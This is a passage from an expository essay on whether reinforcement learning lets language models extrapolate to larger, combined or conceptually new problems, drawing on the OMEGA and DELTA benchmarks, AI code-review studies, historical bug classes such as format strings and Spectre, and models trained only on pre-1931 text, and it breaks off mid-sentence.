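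Greatest common divisor problems clearly show growth along a structural axis. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder and repeats. For 21,385 and 2,961, the remainders are 658, 329 and 0, so the answer is 329. The method is the same for numbers of any length. OMEGA's levels run from numbers with 4 to 7 digits up to numbers with 25 or more. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on level 3 from 6% to 10%, or four more problems out of 100. Accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3%, even after training on levels 1 to 4. As with long addition, a fixed rule did not ensure success on longer inputs.

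Stronger models also failed on large problems. Sun, Hu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from early 2025, without further training. The models' accuracy fell from near 100% towards zero as the problems grew. One task was to count the ways of distributing letters among boxes. At level 6, a short program solves a typical example using 36 intermediate results. The researchers estimate that writing out the work would take about 21,000 tokens, well within the models' limits, but the models still failed at this level even with dozens of attempts.

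Calculation slips don't seem to be the main cause of errors on harder problems, although longer calculations leave more room for them. Sun, Hu and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on matrix rank, a problem with a standard step-by-step solution. Calculation fell from about 65% of the written reasoning at level 1 to less than 40% at level 7, while the share taken up by guesses about the answer grew. The calculations the model did carry out were more accurate at the higher levels. It was doing less of the work that the method requires, so it probably wasn't failing because it lacked a concept.

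*Frontier Learning* (2026) describes a method that concentrates training on problems at the edge of what the model can currently do. On one family of puzzles, all the methods compared reached high accuracy on easy levels, but the other methods stopped improving on harder levels after about 200 training steps. Frontier learning reached 47.2% on the hard level, while the others reached at most 18.2%. So a plateau on larger problems may reflect the choice of training problems as well as a limit of the model.

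Success at programming declines similarly as problems get larger. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced DELTA in *RL Grokking Recipe*, applying OMEGA's three comparisons to code. In one task, the model writes a program that simulates balls bouncing inside polygons. After training only on the basic level of this task, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 70–85% of new basic problems, 50–75% of easy ones, 15–50% of medium ones and fewer than 10% of hard ones.

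### Combined problems

In OMEGA, training on separate skills usually did little to improve accuracy on problems that combined them. Accuracy on the separate skills often rose above 69%, but in most settings accuracy on the combined problems rose by about 6 points or less. It did not rise at all on problems that combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots.

The polynomial example shows why "combined" may understate what the test requires. The two polynomials factor into (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so the answer is *x*² + 1. A solver that lists the real roots of each polynomial gets 1 for the first and 2 and −2 for the second, and would wrongly conclude that they have no common factor, because *x*² + 1 is never zero for a real *x*. The solver must instead factor both polynomials completely or realize that Euclid's repeated division also works on polynomials. Using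 Euclid's method this way is arguably a new idea, at least relative to the training set.

In another setting, the model was still weak at one of the skills, reaching about 80% on rotated polygons but only 22% on letter patterns. Accuracy on the combined problems rose from 5% to 20%, the largest gain of all. A low score on combinations is hard to interpret when the model hasn't mastered both parts.

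The model did much better on DELTA's bouncing-ball problems. For example, it practised problems with moving containers and problems with gravity, and was then tested on problems with both. It solved 60–70% of these combined problems, compared with almost none before training. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because a program can often join two modules without any new reasoning.

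Other experiments give conflicting results on whether models can learn to combine skills they practiced separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning teaches new skills by composing old ones. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), their models first learned individual functions, such as *f* and *g*, without seeing the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning then helped them learn the combination and transfer the ability to new settings.

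*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. A model had to solve chains of small algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. When its fine-tuning data included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts greatly improved its performance on them. When the data included no chains, the same reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve the individual parts.

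Going from two parts to five extends a problem along a structural axis, since the model repeats a step it already knows. The disputed step is from one part to two, where the model first has to pass a result from one skill to another. *Composition-RL* (2026) tested a small extension by adding two-part problems to training and testing on three-part ones. Compared with training on ordinary problems, this raised accuracy from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* also recommends training on combined tasks, because practice on separate skills may not be enough and practice on combinations improves the separate skills too.

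A problem's difficulty depends on how its parts fit together as well as how many there are. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one solution is 3 × 7 + 5. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with unfamiliar shapes. But they continued to have more trouble with expressions nested to the right, such as *a* − (*b* × (*c* + *d*)), than with other shapes of the same depth. This may be because a model that writes from left to right has to choose *a* before it has worked out the rest. Counting operations would not capture this difference in difficulty, since ((*a* + *b*) × *c*) − *d* also has three.

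### Problems that call for another method

On OMEGA's transformative tests, the base model mostly scored below 20%. After training, its accuracy was near zero in most settings, although it improved on problems the familiar method solves. Accuracy rose by 10 points in one setting, on circles. Sun, Hu and colleagues read the solutions and found that the model was still using the familiar method and succeeding on the simpler variants.

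These results fit the idea that models can't find new strategies, but Sun, Hu and colleagues decided what counted as new. They aimed for test problems on which the familiar method fails or becomes unmanageable. Their examples vary in how well they meet this standard:

- One test asks for the solution of *x*⁵ + 10*x*³ + 20*x* − 4 = 0. In training, the model learned to try out fractions, but no fraction solves this equation. Substituting *x* = *t* − 2/*t* turns it into a quadratic equation in *t*⁵, which is easy to solve. Few people would think of this without having seen something similar.
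- Another test asks for the number of paths across a 10 by 10 grid, moving only right or up, when a wall leaves a single gap. The intended insight is that the path is free to vary only before the wall, which leaves 10 possibilities. But the ordinary method, adding up the ways to reach each square from its neighbours, also gives 10 with little work.
- A third asks for the rank of a matrix whose entries alternate between 1 and 0 like the colours of a chessboard. The rank is the number of rows that remain after elimination, the routine that the model practised. Here every row is a copy of the first or the second, so elimination quickly leaves two rows. The intended solution, which writes the matrix as a sum of two simpler ones, is elegant but unnecessary.

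All of these methods probably appear in pretraining data. For example, introductions to combinatorics teach counting everything and subtracting the exceptions, which gives 3ⁿ − 3 here. So OMEGA's transformative tests mostly measure whether a model will switch to a method that its recent training didn't use. That makes them more like the domino puzzle than the discovery of relativity.

The matrix problems also show that training can make the switch less likely. Training raised the model's accuracy on ordinary rank problems by 56 points but lowered its accuracy on the transformative ones from 70% to about 40%. If the test had 20 problems, that is a fall from 14 right answers to 8, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But the model clearly had some way of solving the transformative problems before training, so a low score afterwards can't show that it lacked the idea.

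Training on unrelated skills can lower a model's accuracy. In one of the compositional settings, Sun, Hu and colleagues tested a model on problems that combine matrix rank with probability. Training on those two skills raised its accuracy from 30% to 38%, but training on linear equations and greatest common divisors instead lowered it from 30% to 12%. So training on a thousand narrow problems may lower accuracy on a very different test simply because the problems are narrow.

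Results on DELTA's transformative test problems were also near zero. These problems start the ball in positions from which it bounces along a path that repeats exactly. Sun, Cao and colleagues think that solving them requires discovering new regularities. But a sufficiently precise simulation would presumably handle a repeating path like any other, so small numerical errors could explain some of the failures.

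Larger models may not fail in the same places. In OMEGA's tests, o3-mini and o4-mini did well on several combined problems, although all four larger models struggled with some of the transformative ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists more recent overall OMEGA scores of 53.4% for Olmo 3.1 Think, 50.8% for Qwen 3 VL Think and 47.7% for Qwen 3, each with 32 billion parameters. These overall scores don't show how much of the improvement came from transformative problems. None of the leading models of 2026 appears to have a published score on the benchmark.

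### Controlling what pretraining contained

OMEGA controls the fine-tuning problems but not the pretraining text, which probably matters at least as much. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that on harder problems, the mix of pretraining data affected the success of reinforcement learning more than model size did. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained chess models of up to 1 billion parameters and found that how well a model had learned its pretraining data predicted its performance after reinforcement learning.

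Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed the uncertainty by pretraining small models of 100 million parameters from scratch. They trained the models only on generated word problems. For example, if a zoo has 6 lions, twice as many goats, and 5 fewer birds than goats, how many animals does it have? Finding the answer, 25, takes four operations. They counted an attempt as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

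The first experiment tested greater depth. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and reinforcement learning then used problems from a chosen range. On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning made single attempts more accurate but did not increase the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 128 attempts. So it made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

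Longer problems gave a different result. The pretrained model occasionally solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved any with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on the 11-to-14 range increased the share solved within 128 attempts in both ranges, by up to 42 percentage points. Problems with 15 to 20 operations were longer than any in pretraining or reinforcement learning, so solving them was extrapolation from all the model's training data. Nobody could establish this for a model trained on internet text. Training on problems that were already familiar or far too hard did not have the same benefit.

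In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the setting of the stories, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, but kept the arithmetic the same. The pretraining data included problems with up to 20 operations in the first setting but only two-operation problems in the second, and they varied the second setting's share of the data. Half of the reinforcement learning then used the second setting. The model failed to carry over its skills when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

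A reader would hardly notice the change from zoos to schools, and the model had already learned all the arithmetic. But rewarding right answers didn't help without enough earlier exposure to the new setting. So pretraining may have to connect a skill to a problem's subject before the model can use it there. These models were tiny, though, and 1% of their data was still about 100 million tokens. Large language models are trained on text about both zoos and schools, so the result is more relevant to obscure subjects and private codebases.

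### A puzzle language that no model had seen

DELTA takes another approach to the same difficulty, using problems that could not have been in the pretraining text. In the 2010 computer game Manufactoria, robots carry strips of coloured tape through a factory that the player builds from two kinds of parts. One kind removes the tape's first colour and sends the robot in a direction that depends on that colour. The other adds a colour to the end of the tape. Sun, Cao and colleagues invented a text notation for these factories and wrote new puzzles. In one family of puzzles, the player must build a factory that accepts only tapes with a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

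Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the test puzzles in this family, even with 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions failed, because there were no successes to reward. So they first rewarded the model for each test tape that its factory handled correctly. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, with complete solutions still below 1%. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. Accuracy barely changed for about 450 more steps before rising quickly to nearly 100%.

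This is good evidence that training can produce abilities that don't show up in 128 attempts. It is less clear whether the model had to form a new concept, because the prompt explained the notation and textbooks have long covered machines that recognize patterns by moving between a few states. Sun, Cao and colleagues argue, though, that the limited parts call for strategies unlike those of ordinary programming. In terms of Solomonoff's conceptual jump size, the solution may have been a very improbable combination of known ideas. If so, partial credit would have helped in the same way as confirming the operations of a long solution one at a time.

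The partial credit came from automatic tests on the same family of puzzles that the model eventually solved. So the model learned to solve hard problems from reliable labels on hard problems, which an oversight target lacks. The result shows that a model can get past an apparent limit, but not that easy labels would be enough.

Sun, Cao and colleagues tried easier puzzles in place of partial credit. After some basic training, one copy of the model practised on tapes that match a repeating pattern. Another practised on tapes that represent numbers, with blue as 1 and red as 0, and had to accept those above a threshold. The two families were about equally difficult, judging by the average performance of four language models. Both copies then trained on the original family, with rewards only for complete solutions. The copy that had practised on patterns mastered it almost completely, while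 the copy that had practised on numbers made little progress. Difficulty scores alone would have given a developer no reason to choose one practice family over the other.

With partial credit, the model learned to handle somewhat more of the test tapes on a harder family of puzzles, but it never produced a complete solution. Sun, Cao and colleagues attribute this to the model's capacity and the puzzles' difficulty. They did not establish whether those puzzles need longer factories or a different idea.

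## Why some code bugs are hard to find

OMEGA and DELTA classify each test problem in advance as larger, combined or different in method. Nobody sorts real bugs this way, and a single bug can be hard for several reasons. The table lists five features that can make a bug hard to find, the kind of difficulty each most resembles, and why someone might disagree.

| Feature | Kind of difficulty | Possible objection |
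|---|---|---|
| Many lines to read | Growth | Longer code often does more kinds of things as well |
| Many files and calls to trace | Growth | What a call does may depend on rules that appear nowhere in the code |
| A rare coincidence of conditions | Combination | The fault may lie entirely in the interaction, which the parts don't reveal |
| An unfamiliar kind of fault | Missing concept | The fault may combine ideas that the reviewer already has |
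| An intention that nobody stated | None of the three | The intention may be written down somewhere the reviewer could look |

### Inserted and natural bugs

Researchers can control what makes a bug hard by inserting it themselves. *BuggyMLE* (2026) tests AI agents on repairing machine-learning code with inserted faults. It measures the effect of each fault separately and adds decoys, which are changes that don't affect the result. An agent that edits only decoys fails the review, even if the program's score recovers. Researchers can then make the task larger in a known way by adding more faults.

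Inserted bugs tend to sit in tidier code than natural ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) made 100 test cases by inserting bugs into eight code templates, and took another 50 from real bug fixes. The real changes had a median length of 117 lines and mixed the relevant code with reformatting and unrelated restructuring. If a reviewer did better on the inserted bugs, the reason could be the length of the changes, the unrelated edits or the bugs themselves.

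OpenAI's CriticGPT, a code critic from 2024, learned largely from bugs that people had inserted into ChatGPT's answers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on only naturally occurring bugs. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private code repositories at a large company. In each task, an AI agent reviews a proposed change that introduced a bug, without being told that there is one. It succeeds if one of its five most important comments identifies the bug.

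In half of the open-source tasks, human reviewers had caught the bug before accepting the change, and in the other half they had missed it and somebody found it later. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. It averaged 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier.

The benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has recognized yet. The models may also have seen some of the open-source fixes during pretraining. On the private repositories, which were certainly not in the training data, performance dropped by up to 25.5%.

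### More to read and more to trace

Earlier studies had found that human reviewers do worse on large changes and on faults that depend on code elsewhere. Yang, He and colleagues found the same for AI agents. With the other measured features held equal, making a change one standard deviation larger would lower a 50% chance of detection to 37%. Having the bug visible in the changed lines would raise a 50% chance to 72%. The size of the whole project had no significant effect, perhaps because a reviewer only has to read the part that a change touches.

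Evidence conflicts on whether language models find security flaws less reliably in longer functions. *SecVulEval* (Ahmed, Harzevili and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on a sample that included 120 C and C++ functions with security flaws. Depending on the model, the median length was 14 to 33 lines for the functions in which it detected a flaw and 64 to 71 lines for those it missed. But *SoK* (2025) sorted functions into four groups by length, with equal numbers of flawed and sound ones in each, and found that six models did better on the longer functions. It suggests that longer functions give more context. Neither study put the same flaw into functions of different lengths, so the long functions may have contained different kinds of flaws from the short ones.

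Evidence from whole files suggests that some bugs are hard to find because the file is long. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) reports that models were less likely to detect a flaw in a larger file or near the end of a file. This held for every model and type of flaw in the study, even when the file was well within the model's input limit. Splitting the file into pieces could raise detection rates, though presumably only for flaws that fit within one piece.

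Agents seem to have more trouble working out what code does than finding the faulty file. In CRBugBench, they opened that file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but diagnosed the bug correctly in only 56.2%. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) similarly reports that models often lose track of the order in which code runs when its control structures are complex. Following that order can use one fixed rule at every length, but this isn't enough for the length theorem to apply, since the theorem doesn't cover the redirected pointer, which also used one fixed rule.

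Some bugs are hard for a model to find because they take more searching than its computing budget allows. When Yang, He and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from low to its maximum, its detection rate rose from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. The model's training was the same in both cases, so the additional bugs can't have needed a concept that it lacked. The result doesn't explain why it missed the remaining 43%.

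Some bugs went unreported because the standard prompt told agents to mention only important findings. Asking for a more comprehensive review raised detection by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more. A low score can therefore partly reflect what a reviewer chooses to report.

### Rare coincidences

Some bugs need several conditions to occur together. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe one that Anthropic's model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had been there for 27 years, and it combined three mistakes:

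- The code checked the end of a range of numbers but not its start.
- It could try to extend a list immediately after deleting the list's only entry.
- It compared numbers in a way that gives wrong answers when they are extremely far apart.

The first mistake is normally harmless. The second looks impossible to trigger, because a number would have to be below one limit and above a higher one. The faulty comparison can treat a number as meeting both conditions, but only if the number is far outside the normal range, which the missing check allows.

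This bug is a good example of combination because programmers have known each type of mistake in it for decades. Knowing the parts may not be enough to find the bug, since a reviewer who judged each mistake separately could reasonably pass all three. The additive rule similarly fails when the contributions interact.

A 16-year-old flaw that the same model found in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, is harder to classify. The program numbers the slices of each video frame and reserves one number to mean "no slice". Real frames have only a handful of slices, so the count never reaches the reserved number. If a frame has more than 65,000 slices, the count does reach it, and the program then treats an empty position as part of the picture. The flaw combines a reserved value with an unlimited counter, but it is also a case of growth in magnitude, because the code works for every frame of ordinary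 size. Testers had run FFmpeg on millions of random files without finding the flaw.

Finding such bugs takes a lot of searching. Anthropic ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. In Solomonoff's terms, the right combination had a low probability but was cheap to test.

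The search was practical because software can check for memory errors while a program runs. Without that check, a thousand runs could have produced more false alarms than people could examine. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, confirmed all 112 bugs that Anthropic had reported using an earlier model.

### Weakness classes left out of training

Researchers can test unfamiliar kinds of flaw by leaving some kinds out of the training labels. They usually sort flaws by the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) trained probes on language models' activations using four weakness classes from this catalogue, then gave the probes pairs of programs, one flawed and one repaired. The table shows how often a probe scored the flawed version higher. Guessing would give 50%.

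| Model | Flaws from the four trained classes | Flaws from other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 75.9% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 79.8% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Devstral-Small | 67.1% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 66.3% | 66.7% |

Every probe did better than chance on the other classes. Two lost about 10 percentage points, two lost less than 3, and one lost nothing. But the classes were missing only from the probes' labels. The language models' pretraining data almost certainly covered them, so the probes could use concepts the models had already learned.

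Different classes of bug may also be similar. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. *RESCUE* (2025), a study of writing secure code rather than finding flaws, points out that variants of this bug have similar structures. A detector that has learned one variant may recognize another without learning a new concept.

Detectors can fail on familiar classes of flaws too, so a failure on unseen classes doesn't prove that a concept is missing. Li et al. (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, found that models trained on existing collections of flaws did poorly on an independent benchmark of 25 well-known classes. They suspect that some of the collections encourage memorization. A small model trained on their own collection scored 58.4% on test cases from that collection and 76.7% on the independent benchmark. In *From Lab to Reality* (2025),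 one specialized detector distinguished flawed from repaired code in only 18% of the pairs in one of its better classes.

None of these studies removed a class of fault from the pretraining data. Past code reviews are a rough substitute for such an experiment, because reviewers before a certain date had not learned about some kinds of fault from any source.

### Format strings

C programs often print text with a function called printf. Its first input is a template, in which markers such as %s show where to insert other data. A programmer who wants to print text unchanged may carelessly use that text as the template. This works as long as the text contains no markers. But a stranger who writes the text can include markers, and printf will process them, which can reveal or change the contents of the program's memory.

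Around 1990, researchers at the University of Wisconsin fed random input to a Unix program and crashed it through a format-string bug. They described the problem as an interaction between two parts of the program. In 1999, Tymm Twillman showed that a bug of this type made a file server insecure. After many similar discoveries in 2000, security specialists treated format-string bugs as a separate class.

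A careful reviewer in 1995 could have read in the manual what every marker does, and would have known that input from strangers can be dangerous, because attackers were already exploiting buffer overflows. But the reviewer lacked the idea that a template is a set of instructions, so a stranger must never write one. That idea is a short combination of known ones, like colouring the grid in the domino puzzle, but people had little reason to think of it.

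Once people knew to look for format-string flaws, checking for them became routine. A compiler, which translates source code for the machine, can warn whenever a template isn't fixed text. In *VulnScout-C* (2026), a small detector found 83.3% of these flaws with no false alarms, though that could mean five out of only six flawed programs.

A format-string bug can be a single short line, so practice on longer code would not have taught a reviewer to recognize one. Suppose a developer in 1995 had trained a reviewer on buffer overflows spread over more and more files. The reviewer could have become excellent at tracing memory and still missed every format-string bug. The experts who labelled its training data would have missed them too.

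### Spectre

Before reading from a list, a well-written program checks that the requested position is inside the list. Under the programming language's rules, the read never happens if the check fails. But a modern processor may guess the result before the check finishes, continue working, and discard the work if the guess was wrong. In January 2018, researchers disclosed that the discarded work leaves traces in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. Another program can infer secret data from these traces by measuring how long memory takes to respond. The researchers named this kind of attack Spectre.

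Before 2018, reviewers could have traced a program vulnerable to Spectre perfectly and found nothing wrong. They judged code by the language's rules, under which a step that the program doesn't take has no effects. Those rules don't mention the processor's guesses about which step comes next, so they can't describe the fault. Describing it required a concept that no combination of existing terms could produce.

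With a wider vocabulary, Spectre looks more like a combination of known ideas than a new one. Processor designers had for decades built chips that guess which instructions to run next, and cryptographers had shown in the 1990s and 2000s that timing can reveal secrets. Jann Horn at Google and a group that included Paul Kocher discovered Spectre independently, which suggests that these ideas were ready to be combined. A skeptic could therefore say that a reviewer trained on both processor manuals and cryptography papers would have had every concept needed to find it.

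Such a reviewer would still have had to question the standard everyone used to label code. Format-string bugs made programs misbehave by the existing standard, although few people had noticed, whereas Spectre required a new standard. Code that experts had correctly called safe under the language's rules became unsafe under the new standard, even though the code hadn't changed. This violates the extrapolation theorems' assumption that one rule gives the right labels in both training and testing.

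### What maintainers saw in 2026

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that AI tools find new instances of established kinds of error, but that none has reported a new kind. By then, the tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl within about ten months. Software maintainers like him would be among the first to notice if today's AI reviewers often found new kinds of error.

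Mozilla had a similar experience when Mythos Preview found 271 unknown security flaws in Firefox 150, some of them up to 20 years old, The Decoder reports. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said an elite human researcher could have found every bug seen so far, according to SecurityWeek. He doesn't expect future models to discover kinds of flaw that people can't understand. Mozilla also saw no category of flaw that humans can find and the model can't, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*.

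These statements suggest that the old bugs survived because there was so much code and the conditions were rare, more than because reviewers lacked a concept. But SecurityWeek notes that Mozilla had not published the types of the 271 flaws, so outsiders couldn't check the claim. Many other findings are still private. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629.

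The search methods also work best on known kinds of fault. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because software can confirm them reliably. But a tool that detects illegal memory access can't confirm other kinds of fault. In 2017, it would have found no fault in programs vulnerable to Spectre, because every access was legal under the language's rules. Nobody can build a tool to confirm a new kind of fault until somebody understands it, so a search that relies on existing tools would probably miss it.

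A bug can belong to a known class and still take an unusual insight to find, because the class describes what goes wrong but not much of the reasoning needed to discover it. The OpenBSD bug ends with a program writing to an invalid address, which is one of the most familiar faults, but finding it required noticing that an apparently impossible condition could occur.

### Code that nobody can judge without knowing its purpose

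A reviewer can understand everything a program does and still not know whether it is right. Suppose a ticket website contains the condition "age > 18", which admits people aged 19 and over and turns away 18-year-olds. This is a bug if the owner meant to admit all adults, including 18-year-olds, but not if the event is only for people aged 19 and over. A reviewer can't tell which from the code, even though the condition fits on one line, has no rare interactions and uses concepts that any reviewer knows.

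Suppose that 60% of the programs containing this condition are right and 40% are wrong, and that nothing else in the code shows which. A reviewer who sees only the code can't be right more than 60% of the time, no matter how well trained or how good at reasoning, because the correct label depends on a fact outside the input. The extrapolation theorems assume that the input determines the label, so they don't apply here, even to code of the same length as the training examples.

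Reviewers can often find what the code is meant to do in documentation, tests or earlier discussions. The problem then becomes a longer search, which may be a case of growth. Three of the five security flaws that the Mythos report on curl listed as confirmed were behaviour that curl's documentation already described. Stenberg's team classed a fourth as an ordinary bug and accepted only one as a security flaw. The model's descriptions of curl's behaviour were accurate enough, but it misjudged what curl's developers promise users.

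Missing knowledge of a project probably explains some of the drop in performance on private code in CRBugBench. Bugs in the private repositories more often required knowledge of the project, and 22.8% were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. This difference in visibility accounts for only about 20% of the performance gap. Human reviewers did better on maintainability problems, such as code that will be hard to change later, which depend on a project's plans and habits, while AI agents did better on severe bugs and reliability.

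Some bugs are hard to find because the missing facts are about the outside world. One CRBugBench task involved yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos from websites. Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on them, and found that it worked on only two of nine livestream pages. Reading the code more carefully could not have revealed this, because the answer depended on how the websites were built. Agents seldom run such experiments. On average, they ran code in 8% of their steps.

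A supervisor can sometimes remove the difficulty by writing down what the program should do. *VulInstruct* (2025) describes a method that gives language models security specifications, explicit statements of what safe code must guarantee. For both common and rare classes of weakness, the method did better than the alternatives tested. But a statement of intent helps only if the reviewer compares the code with it. In a CRBugBench task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a code comment and the description of the change both stated the intended behaviour. The code didn't implement it, but every model approved the faulty condition.

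## Whether novel research questions need new concepts

Spectre required a new standard for judging code, but before 2018 few people could have named the idea that reviewers were missing. Similarly, until somebody answers an open research question, we can't tell whether the answer takes a longer calculation, a new combination of known methods or a new concept. Some researchers have therefore chosen questions that have since been answered, and trained models on text from before anyone knew the answers.

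### Models that have read only old text

A *frozen-knowledge model* is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. As long as the data contains no later text, we can say that a concept is absent from all of it, whereas with an ordinary language model we can usually say only that the concept is absent from the labelled examples.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They tested vintage models of this kind on programming digital computers, which did not exist in 1930. The prompt contained a few short Python programs, and the model had 100 attempts at each new problem.

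Models trained on web text did far better. The vintage models' correct programs were all either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. But people had used ciphers like this for two thousand years, and any arithmetic book explains that subtraction undoes addition. The model only had to apply an old idea in a new notation, and the prompt showed examples of that notation.

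Levine and colleagues suggest later inventions as harder tests, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. They have not reported results on these.

Two other models stop earlier. Machina Mirabilis, whose model is called GPT-1900, uses text from before 1900. TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present in *A Language Model from 1913*, uses 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of them from books in Harvard's library. Luo and colleagues compared all three models on school science questions and on their memory for historical events:

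| Model | Parameters | Easier school science questions | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The last two columns show how often a version of the model tuned to answer questions gave correct information about an event beyond what the question stated. The science questions are multiple-choice, and guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with only 4 billion parameters, answered 77.4% of them correctly.

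Any success in the last column is a sign that later knowledge has leaked in. TypewriterLM recalled the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Luo and colleagues traced to a long-running publication that the library catalogue dated by the year of its first volume. Talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws from his first term. The low percentages are only mildly reassuring, because a model that recalls a fifth of the events it should recall will probably also miss most of what leaked.

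Modern knowledge can also leak in during fine-tuning, because the example answers usually come from modern people or modern models. GPT-1900 learned from answers that a modern language model had written freely, so if it produced a sentence that sounded like relativity, the idea could have come from those answers. Luo and colleagues avoided this by allowing only answers whose words, apart from common function words, came from a passage written before 1914.

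### How much a success or failure would tell us

Suppose a language model of talkie's size would discover relativity in only 1% of trials even if language models can form new physical concepts. The chance of failure in a trial would then be 99% if they can and 100% if they can't, so a single failure would be little evidence that they can't. Talkie gets more than four in ten of the easier school science questions wrong, so it could fail to discover relativity because it can't do the algebra.

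Larger models would help, but they need more text, and the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. The old text is also of lower quality because the software that reads it from scanned pages makes mistakes. Levine and colleagues trained a model with the same design as talkie on web text, and talkie did worse than that model even on questions that made sense in 1930. They suspect that scanning errors and differences in subject matter explain part of the gap.

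Leaks create the opposite problem, because a single modern encyclopedia article in the training data could let the model recall a theory it appears to discover. Nobody can read 260 billion tokens to rule that out. A convincing success would probably have to include the steps the model took to reach the theory, with errors and dead ends that no modern account contains.

### The Einstein Test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A proposal from May 2026, called the Einstein Test, turns this kind of question into a formal procedure:

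1. Developers submit the design of their AI system and its training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough that the developers don't know about in advance.
3. The committee collects all the knowledge available before the breakthrough. The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test.
4. The testing team directs the system to the problem that scientists faced at the time, without revealing which clues turned out to matter.
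5. When the system asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, experts supply the result. If the experiment was not possible, the system can design another, and the experts arrange for somebody to carry it out.
6. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one or improves on it.

The fifth step makes the test fairer than giving a model with frozen knowledge a single prompt, because scientists can also seek answers from experiments and observations. The fourth step is harder to get right. One of the proposal's examples, for special relativity, is to ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had measured this effect in 1905, and it is one of the theory's most surprising consequences. A system given this question would already know that time can pass at different rates, which was the idea it was supposed to find.

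If "formally equivalent" means having the same equations, a system could also pass without changing the concept of time as Einstein did. By 1904 Hendrik Lorentz had published nearly the same equations that Einstein derived in 1905, but he kept the aether and a single true time. The finished version of his theory makes the same predictions as special relativity, so a system could pass by completing it. To rule this out, the committee would have to judge the interpretation as well as the equations.

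Luo and colleagues mention such tests as a reason to build leak-free models, but they did not test TypewriterLM on a scientific discovery.

### Zahavy's argument that language models can't form axioms

Some researchers expect language models to fail such tests at any size. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that they can generalize from data and derive consequences, but can't form the axioms of a new theory, the statements that it assumes without proof. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, uses a distinction between three kinds of reasoning that goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The use-after-free bug can illustrate all three:

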